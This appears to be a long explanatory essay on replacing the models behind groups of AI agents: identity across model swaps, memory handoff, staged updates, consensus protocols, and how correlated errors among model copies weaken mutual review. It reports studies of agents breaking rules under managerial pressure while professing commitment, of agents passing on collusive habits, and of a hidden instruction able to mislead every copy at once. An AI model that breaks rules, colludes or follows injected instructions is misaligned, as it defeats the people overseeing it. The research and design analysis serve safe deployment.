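After all nine agents receive a new model, the overlap is complete if one counts roles and memories, and zero if one counts models. Which to count depends on what the group is supposed to preserve. A rule that two reviewers must approve every change is part of the role, and knowledge of last year's failures is part of the memory. It is harder to say whether an agent's behavior under pressure comes from its role, its memory or its model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a combination of a model, an external state (its role description, memories and standing rules) and a protocol that sets out its task. They tested whether an agent's conduct stays the same when only the model changes.

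### The same memory with a different model

Kang and colleagues gave three models from different developers (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same description of themselves as a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memory of refusing to cut corners on three occasions. Each model then chose what to do in scenarios from twelve regulated fields. In some scenarios, a manager pressed it to break a rule, or somebody argued that the rule did not apply. After each choice, the researchers challenged the decision and recorded the model's final answer. They did 5,760 runs, including some without the description and memory.

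Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A separate model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for commitment to the rules, and every answer scored at least 4. The models differed more in their final choices, with Gemma following the rules in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 per cent and GLM in 93.8 per cent. Running the same model a second time changed its figure by less than one percentage point.

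GLM broke the rules about twice as often as Gemma, even though these gaps look small. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM could double a group's violations, and asking the agents whether they intended to comply would not reveal the change. The evidence for this pair is fairly good. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They found no clear difference between GLM and DeepSeek, so some replacements may not change this kind of conduct.

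The description and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, which moved it from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant, but they had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. An operator therefore can't assume that a memory that kept one model to the rules will do the same for its successor. Adding a note that the agent had new infrastructure but the same values made no significant difference to any model.

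Successive versions of one model may differ less than models from three developers. The researchers also wrote the short text that served as the memory, whereas a real successor would inherit what its predecessor had done.

### Habits in an inherited history

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested histories that a predecessor had actually produced. The agents worked through linked tasks, such as buying a series of products that had to be compatible and fit a budget. One model handled the first part of the series, and another took over with the full history, including its predecessor's reasoning.

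The successors picked up some of their predecessors' habits. In one shopping task, a small model with its own history used short search queries and bought the wrong item. When it inherited a larger model's history, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger model mentioned the budget less often and checked its work less often.

Successors generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. The pattern held even when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so the predecessor's results can't fully explain it. Copied habits are a plausible cause, though the study doesn't prove this.

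An upgrade normally replaces a weaker model with a stronger one, and in that case passing on the full history works less well than passing on a summary. When the larger model took over from the smaller, it completed an average of 23.7 per cent of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9 per cent with a summary. When the smaller model took over from the larger, the averages were 28.6 per cent with the full history and 14.7 per cent with a summary. Choi and colleagues therefore developed a method that passes on the stronger model's history in full and summarises only the weaker model's. Over repeated swaps, it generally did better than treating both models' histories the same way.

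Old habits can survive even when all the agents are updated at once, because the new models learn them from the records. An agent that stays can also pass them on. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that a shared bad habit disappeared when both agents in a pair were replaced, but could form again when one of them stayed.

### Whether a successor can use old memories

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) studied knowledge instead of habits. They invented 48 histories and asked 160 questions about each, using random codes as the answers so that no model could know them from training. Two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, stored the histories either as free-form notes or as records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's.

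| Model answering | From its own notes | From the other model's notes | From its own fixed-format records | From the other model's fixed-format records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did much worse with Llama's. The two effects nearly cancel out, so averaging them would make it look as if changing models hardly matters. The difference seems to come mainly from the quality of the notes. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes preserved 86 per cent of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65 per cent. Missing or damaged content in the notes accounted for about four fifths of the lost accuracy, so a better model that takes over a weaker one's notes is still limited by what they leave out.

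The fixed-format records transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed the format for the kind of facts in these histories. A group's reasons for a decision may not fit it.

When the original history was still available, Qwen could rebuild its notes well enough to recover 90 per cent of their normal performance in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it reached its output limit before finishing. Rewriting the old notes without the original history never recovered 90 per cent either.

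Goyal and Ray also tested a half-finished update. Many agents find relevant memories with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Moving the whole memory to a newer embedding model raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 per cent. Moving only half of it produced about two fifths of that gain, bringing accuracy to 47.5 per cent. The old and new lists have the same length, so the system kept running without an error message, even though comparing an old list with a new one no longer properly measured similarity in meaning.

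If several agents share one memory, an operator who updates it passage by passage will get poor results until the update is finished. Goyal and Ray recommend building a complete new index beside the old one and switching over when it is ready. The operator could still replace the agents' models in stages, but should switch the shared index all at once.

### Notes written from notes

A group can lose knowledge even when every agent runs on the same model. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) introduces 56 small text games with hidden rules. One has dials, buttons and lamps, and the player must discover that two of the lamps show the right dial settings. Each attempt, or "life", starts from a different situation, so a successor needs to know the rules and not just a winning sequence of moves.

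In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. After eight agents, the chain performed as well as the single agent had after about four lives, though this figure ranged from 2.5 to 4.1 across the six models.

Agents that received a note of that length from the game's designer almost always succeeded, so the rules did fit. To find out where the knowledge was lost, Liu ran two more versions of the chain. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models, on the ten games where it lost most. Scores are out of 5, averaged over the last four lives.

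| Arrangement | What each new agent receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agents, each writing from the last note and its own life | a 300-character note | 1.65 |
| Eight agents, each writing from the record of every life so far | a 300-character note | 3.47 |
| Eight agents with no notes | the record of every earlier life | 4.29 |
| One agent for all eight lives | its own full history | 4.24 |

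Changing the agent caused no loss if the successor received the complete record. Most of the loss, 1.82 of 2.59 points, arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. This accounted for 82 per cent of the loss for another strong model and 40 per cent for a weaker one. Across all 56 games, the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol was much smaller, at 0.64 points, and letting the writers see the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

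Some rules take several successive agents to work out. An agent may see a lamp blink, not know that it matters and leave it out of the note. The next agent sees a different lamp blink and has nothing to compare it with. A fact recorded correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. False statements were rare, but the next agent repeated 60 per cent of them.

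Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Longer notes helped much more. With a limit of 1,500 characters, the score on the ten games rose from 1.65 to 3.83. The longer notes probably had room for observations that nobody yet understood.

In these games, a newcomer with the full record did as well as a veteran, which weakens the case for keeping old agents just for their experience. But the record covered only eight short lives, so a model could read it all at once. A collective that had worked for years would have far too much material for that, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out. Liu's results suggest that the operator should keep the original records and have agents write each new summary from them. If the originals are gone, agents that stay for several rounds might work out rules that no single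 round reveals, but Liu did not test chains with such overlap.

### Rules that belong to the role

A successor might not follow the notes it is left. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a team of coding agents turn its experience into rules that software enforces. In one example, an agent changes how a shared part of a program works and breaks code that a colleague is writing. After several such failures, an agent proposes that another member must check these changes against the written specification and recent test results. If the team adopts the proposal, the system assigns the duty to whoever holds the reviewer's role and can block a change that lacks the required evidence.

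In one 336-step run, an agent proposed such a rule at step 12, the team adopted it at step 21, and the software first enforced it at step 26. The team amended it twice. A new reviewer with an empty memory would have had the same duty.

To test this, Du and colleagues gave new projects to entirely new teams, with no access to the old teams' code or private memories. Teams without inherited rules passed 25.4 per cent of the tests of how their software behaved. Teams that received the old rules as text passed 34.6 per cent, and teams that also had the rules enforced by software passed 41.2 per cent. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points. In a separate experiment, teams that developed their own rules met 22.2 per cent of their projects' requirements in full with enforcement and 15.0 per cent without it.

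These teams benefited from their predecessors' experience even though no members had stayed, much as a new House of Representatives keeps the statutes and precedents of earlier ones. The study didn't include partly renewed teams, so it doesn't show whether keeping a few veterans would have helped further. Veterans might know why a rule exists and when it no longer makes sense, whereas the software would enforce even a bad rule until someone changed it.

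Shared rules also let the operator bypass staggering. Anyone who can edit the rules can change the whole group's conduct in a day, even if the agents are replaced over a year.

### Preparing a newcomer

A better model can make a team worse when it first joins. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three models that took turns adding to a shared discussion. In one test they replaced the smallest member with a newer model that had about five times as many parameters. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18 per cent and recovered only gradually.

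In another version, the researchers adjusted the new model before it joined the team. They used 500 situations from the team's discussions and trained the model until the probabilities it gave to each successive piece of text were close to those given by the model it was replacing. This largely removed the initial drop, and the team finished well ahead of the team that had swapped models directly. It also did better than a team that restarted its training from scratch.

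Xie and colleagues also identified a problem with updating agents one at a time, which is that each update changes the discussion the other agents respond to. If the trainers recorded all their sample discussions before the first update, the second agent learns from discussions with a colleague that has since changed, and the third from discussions with two such colleagues. If each update made with new samples adds one unit to the possible loss, the limit on the total loss for a team of n agents is n units. With the old samples, the limit is n + n(n − 1)/2. For a team of three, the limit is 3 units with new samples and 6 with old ones. For a team of eight, it is 8 with new samples and 36 with old ones.

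An experiment with eight small models supported this. The team scored 87.9 per cent on a mathematics test when the trainers took new samples after each update, and 58.7 per cent when they reused the old ones. In a team of three larger models, taking new samples increased the computation required by about 11 per cent. An operator who updates a group in stages should therefore test each new agent with the current group, not with a recording of the earlier one.

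The size of the disruption also depends on the replacement model. When *SAT* (2026) replaced one member of a trained team, the team's overall score fell by about 5 points with the smallest replacement and rose by about 3 with the largest. The effect also depends on which agent is replaced. *IF-MAP* (2026) ranked the agents in six workflows by their influence on the result, and upgrading the agent it selected produced about twice the gain of upgrading one at random. The first US senators drew lots to decide who would leave first, but an operator has good reason to choose, because upgrading the most influential agent offers the largest gain. A faulty new version of that agent could also do the most harm.

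### Overlapping majorities

Computer scientists use overlapping membership in a precise way. Important databases often keep copies on several servers in case one fails, and the servers need to agree on which changes to accept and in what order. In Raft, a method Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, the servers elect a leader by majority vote. The leader sends out each change, which becomes final once a majority of the servers have stored it.

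This works because any two majorities of the same group have at least one server in common. With servers A, B and C, for example, A and B form one majority and B and C another, and both include B. Each server votes only once per election, so two candidates can't both win. It also doesn't vote for a candidate whose records are less up to date than its own, so a new leader always has every final change.

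Changing the list of servers is dangerous because the servers don't all receive the new list at the same moment. For a while, some may count votes by the old list and others by the new one. If an old majority and a new majority have no server in common, they can elect different leaders and accept conflicting changes.

| Change | Old majority | New majority | Do they always share a server? |
|---|---|---|---|
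| Add D to A, B and C | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | yes, because 2 + 3 is more than 4 |
| Add D and E at once | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | no: A and B against C, D and E |
| Replace C with D in one step | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | no: A and C against B and D |
| Remove C from A, B, C and D | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | yes, because 3 + 2 is more than 4 |

Replacing C with D in one step is unsafe, even though it keeps two thirds of the members, the same share as the US Senate guarantees. The safe way is to add D, wait until that change is final, and then remove C. For larger changes, Raft can instead require separate majorities of the old and new groups until the change is complete.

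Unlike senators, AI agents that vote by exchanging messages could vote at the same time under different membership lists if an operator changed the list during a vote. Raft, a consensus algorithm, would help them keep one agreed record of their decisions and rules.

Raft would not keep the agents' judgment the same. It is designed for servers that follow its procedure and pass on exact copies, but an AI agent may misread a rule or apply it differently after its model is replaced. If the agent kept its place on the membership list and its stored records, Raft would not register a change of member.

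### Staged software releases

Software companies have long introduced new versions in stages. They give the new version to a small share of users, compare its errors with those of the old one, and then either extend the release or withdraw it. The company keeps the old version in use mainly to limit the damage and to be able to go back, and nothing has to be passed from the old version to the new one.

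*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a cautious release procedure for systems such as robots that use AI components. The procedure checked each new version, ran it alongside the old one without letting it act, and monitored it after activation so that the operator could restore the old version. Over six rounds of upgrades, the rate of unsafe activations rose in a system that accepted every new version immediately, reaching 100 per cent in the fourth round. The cautious system activated no unsafe versions, and both systems completed a similar share of their tasks. But the immediate upgrades had no checks, so the experiment shows the value of checking and not of spreading an update over time.

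A short first stage can also miss a problem. Suppose the old version breaks the rules in 2.9 per cent of cases where it is under pressure and the new one in 6.2 per cent, the rates Kang and colleagues found for Gemma and GLM. By the usual statistical standard, an operator would need about 620 such cases from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If three agents had the new version and each faced ten such cases a week, collecting the new version's cases would take about 21 weeks. Running test scenarios before the release would be much quicker.

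A staged release also ends once the last agent has switched models, whereas a staggered senate keeps replacing its members indefinitely. To copy the Senate, an operator could divide twelve agents into three classes and move one class to the latest version every four months. Each agent would keep its version for a year, and after the first year the group would always contain three versions. The operator would have to keep old models running, which may be impossible if their provider retires them, and would wait longer for the full benefit of each improvement.

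### A comparison nobody has made

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of staged and simultaneous updates in a larger group of agents that works together for a long time. The nearest experiments replace one member of a small team, as TeamTR did, or the whole team, as Relic did. They use different tasks and measures, so comparing their results can't show which method is better.

Staged and all-at-once replacement would be easier to compare directly in AI agents than in people, because an operator can copy a whole group with its memories. Researchers could let one group work for several months and then make many copies of it. They could update some copies all at once, update others in stages, and leave the rest unchanged. Every copy would need the same records, enforced rules and safety checks, since each of these can preserve knowledge or conduct without overlap between old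 and new agents.

The researchers would also have to keep measuring after the last agent had changed. Halfway through a staged update, the group will probably look more stable than one that changed all at once, because half its agents still run the old version. The old agents would have passed something on only if the staged groups still kept more of their earlier commitments than the other groups did once every agent had the new version.

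## When the members are copies of one model

A staged update guarantees how many members stay, but not how well they can catch mistakes. When 67 US senators stay in office, each can notice something the others have missed, whereas six of nine AI agents left on the old version may all miss the same things because they are copies of one model. Together, the six may be little better at catching mistakes than one of them alone.

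### Counting independent members

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two members tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always wrong together). It can be used to calculate how many independent members a group is equivalent to.

Suppose n members each estimate something, such as the chance that a software change is safe, and the group uses their average. Each estimate misses the truth by a random amount with variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances of v and the n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, then divide by n². The result is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m members with unrelated errors would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

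m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent members in a body of n is n if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if their errors always coincide. For any correlation ρ in between, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members are added.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate in four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to pick the true answer from two options on questions about common misconceptions. The average error correlation was 0.679 between two runs of the same model and 0.396 between runs of two different models. Ten copies of one model therefore count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on different models as about 2.2.

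| Members | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.396 (different models) | At ρ = 0.679 (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Begin and colleagues also let copies of one model bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2 per cent of the time. These differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that adding copies improved accuracy.

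Part of the correlation comes from preference training, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. The exact figures may not carry over to other work, because they come from questions about popular misconceptions, on which everyone tends to make the same mistake.

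### Mistakes that companies share

Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

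Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which explains part of the agreement, but a collective's real cases will also include tempting wrong answers.

Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same company or if both were accurate. The effect of accuracy held even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew them, architecture and size. Upgrading the models in a collective may therefore reduce its mistakes but increase the proportion that all its members make.

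Shared errors also affect how well old agents can check new ones. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers were accepted whenever the marking model had given the same ones. Models more accurate than the marker scored too low, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In a staged update, the agents that stay are usually less accurate than the new ones, so if they review the new agents' work, they will probably reject some improvements and pass the mistakes that both versions make.

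### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers had already faced this problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this and found that the individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

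The usual explanation for why independently written programs fail together, which Ghanem (2026) sets out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 5 per cent of all inputs. If the failures were unrelated, two programs would fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs. But they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5 per cent of all inputs, or ten times as many. The correlation between their errors is about 0.47.

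In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI to repeat an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a first screen of 200 tests and were then run on a million more. On 429 of those tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

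Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left most of those that several shared.

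*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more generally, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that unrelated failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mixture of models, and 24 per cent when they came from one model. Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allows, where a second opinion would be most useful.

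Restarting members in turn doesn't solve the problem either. Some groups of servers protect themselves against faults and break-ins by rebooting one at a time from clean software while the others keep the service running. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a design that can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the servers become faulty within a short window. But if all the servers run the same flawed program, an attacker who finds the flaw may be able to break into every one within that window, and each reboot restores the flaw. Similarly, a collective gains no new protection from replacing old copies, one by one, with fresh copies of the same version.

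### Nine agents, updated one at a time

Suppose nine agents decide by majority whether to approve changes to a company's software, and the operator moves one agent to a new version each month. On one kind of change, the old version always votes yes and the new version always votes no. The third column of the table gives the result. The last column gives the result for a committee of nine members who judge each case independently, when each old member has a 75 per cent chance of voting yes and each new member has a 25 per cent chance.

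| Agents updated | Votes for and against | Decision with copies | Approvals if members judge separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9–0 | approve | 95% |
| 1 | 8–1 | approve | 91% |
| 2 | 7–2 | approve | 84% |
| 3 | 6–3 | approve | 73% |
| 4 | 5–4 | approve | 58% |
| 5 | 4–5 | reject | 42% |
| 6 | 3–6 | reject | 27% |
| 7 | 2–7 | reject | 16% |
| 8 | 1–8 | reject | 9% |
| 9 | 0–9 | reject | 5% |

A committee whose members judge separately becomes stricter gradually, but one made up of copies changes all at once. The first four updates have no effect on the decision, and the fifth reverses it while four of the nine agents still run the old version. Updating all nine together would have caused the same reversal four months earlier, so staging delayed the change but did not make it more gradual.

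This would happen even if the copies were less rigid. If the old version approved 75 per cent of such changes and the new one 25 per cent, but copies of the same version still always voted alike, the larger bloc would decide every case. The committee would therefore approve 75 per cent of the changes until the fifth update and 25 per cent afterwards.

The delay is still useful if the operator watches individual votes, since the committee's decisions alone give no warning. The first updated agent dissents immediately, which leaves the operator four months to find out which version is right.

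### A minority that changes the group's habits

Some of a group's habits don't depend on formal votes. Where agents adapt to one another, these habits may change well before most members are copies of the new version.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of 24 or 48 copies of one model. In each round, two agents each chose one of two letters, and both earned points if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their last few rounds. Once a whole group was using one letter, the researchers introduced committed agents that always chose the other, and looked for the smallest number that could make everyone else switch.

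The answer depended on the model and the letter. Groups that started with no established choice usually settled on a particular one of the two letters, and for most models that letter was harder to replace than the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the favourite letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
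| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents. Individual agents had shown no clear preference between the letters before they played, so an operator who tested a single agent would not have known which habits the group would keep.

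If newly updated agents behave like the committed ones, a nine-agent group with a threshold of 21 per cent would change its habits at the second update instead of the fifth. But new agents might adopt the old agents' habits, and those habits could then persist after every agent has been updated. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because its committed agents were designed to ignore everyone else. Its models are also old, and the agents lost nothing by switching letters, whereas habits that affect how well agents do a task may be harder to change.

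### When the provider changes the model

An operator can stage an update only if it controls which version each agent runs on. Many operators rent a model that runs on the provider's servers, and if the provider alters that model, every agent that uses it changes on the same day. The operator may have planned to keep two thirds of its agents on the old version, but the provider can update them all, much as a president who can dismiss board members at will can ignore their staggered terms.

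It can be hard to tell whether this has happened. Liu (2026, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*) had GPT-4o judge the work of another agent, which adjusted its methods to win better verdicts. In all eight runs in May 2026, the methods the agent had learned on one type of task strongly affected how it handled another. In June, the same procedure showed no effect in any of eight runs, although the model's dated name had not changed. Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it.

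The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Liu reached the model through a reseller, which might have changed something itself, and a new test through another service on 27 June showed the strong effect again. For an operator, though, an unannounced change by a reseller is as disruptive as one by the developer. Even with a fixed version name, the operator relies on whoever runs the model to keep it unchanged. An operator who needs more certainty can store and run the weights of an openly available model, or run the same tests on a rented model every week and look for changes.

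### Keeping habits and catching mistakes

The effect of using copies depends on what the operator wants from overlap. If the aim is to preserve a habit, similarity helps. Each of nine copies handles a case much as the others would, so one remaining member can show newcomers most of what all nine would have done, except where their separate memories would have mattered. If none remains, an operator with the old weights can start another copy, which a senate can't do with a member who has died.

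Members need to differ to catch each other's mistakes. By the effective-number formula, nine copies with an error correlation of 0.679 count as 1.4 independent members. Suppose the old and new versions have a correlation of 0.396 with each other, as different models did in the prediction-market study. When five of the nine agents have the new version, the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.52, and the group counts as 1.7 members. Once all nine have changed, it is back to 1.4. The group is therefore best at catching its own mistakes about halfway through the update. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because successive versions from one developer are likely to share more errors than models from different families.

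Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so staggering their terms is less useful for catching errors. Shared mistakes do much less to weaken staggering as a way of preserving habits. March's simulated organisation had the same problem with errors, because it stopped learning once all its members agreed.

Human institutions have blocs too. If a president fills six of nine seats on a court with people who always vote together, those six decide every case. Real blocs are looser. In 1992, the Republican appointees on the US Supreme Court split over whether to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Judges from one party also tend to agree most on questions that divide the parties. Because they have had different careers, one may notice another's mistake in a tax case that neither party cares about. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots on every subject, including those where nobody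 thought to look for a bloc.

Copies are also easier to mislead all at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this as "monoculture collapse", one of six ways a group of agents can fail. An argument or hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, whereas a lawyer has to persuade five justices who may each object to something different.

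### Ways to make members differ

The most direct remedy is to use models from different families. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, this nearly doubled the benefit of voting among five programs. An operator doesn't need a different model for every seat. With the correlations from the prediction-market study, nine copies of one model count as 1.4 members, nine agents divided equally among three models count as 1.9, and nine different models count as 2.2.

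Mixing models can also mean using worse ones. In the programming study, the most reliable pair of models produced correct results 97 per cent of the time when they voted together, but the better of the two was correct 98 per cent of the time alone. If accurate models keep growing more alike, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, mixing them will help less in future.

Giving copies different instructions is cheaper, but the evidence that it reduces shared errors is mixed. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic and subject expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making some copies' answers more random lowered the correlation by about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the instructions made almost no difference to how often programs failed together. However, they asked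 for step-by-step or unconventional solutions instead of assigning roles, and a programming problem may leave less room for a different point of view.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so operators should measure how much the models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests a method based on file compression. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. For example, two answers might compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together. The distance between them is (600 − 400)/500, or 0.4. If they had almost nothing in common and compressed to 850 bytes together, the distance would be 0.9.

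Tieman and Markou calculated these distances for 703 pairs of models from their answers to open-ended questions, after correcting for which characters the answers contained. They then checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, average agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the answers' meaning showed no such pattern. With meaning and ability held constant, the correlation between distance and shared mistakes was only −0.216. The method can therefore help choose candidates, but it isn't enough to certify that two models are independent.

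Ghanem suggests a more direct test for an agent that reviews another's work. The operator gives the reviewer some flaws its colleague produced and some from elsewhere. If the reviewer misses 30 per cent of the colleague's flaws and 10 per cent of the others, flaws get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two were independent. The operator would have to repeat the test after each update, because a reviewer that was independent of the old version may share the new version's mistakes.

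The operator could also change the voting rule during a staged update so that the committee acts only when both the old and new versions approve, much as Raft can require separate majorities of the old and new servers. In the nine-agent example, every disputed change would then go to a person, and the fifth update would no longer reverse the decision unnoticed. Fixed versions make this rule practical because the operator knows which agents run which version. However, fixing all nine agents to one version would still leave the committee with nine copies of the same model.

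No voting rule can catch a mistake that every version makes, so Ghanem recommends other checks, such as mathematical proofs, conventional testing tools and people who decide what the system is supposed to do. Conventional tests still need careful design. The shared failures in the missile program turned up in only about one random test in 2,400, so a screen of 200 random tests had roughly an 8 per cent chance of including one. Someone who knew the geometry could have tested for the mistake with a single long, flat triangle.
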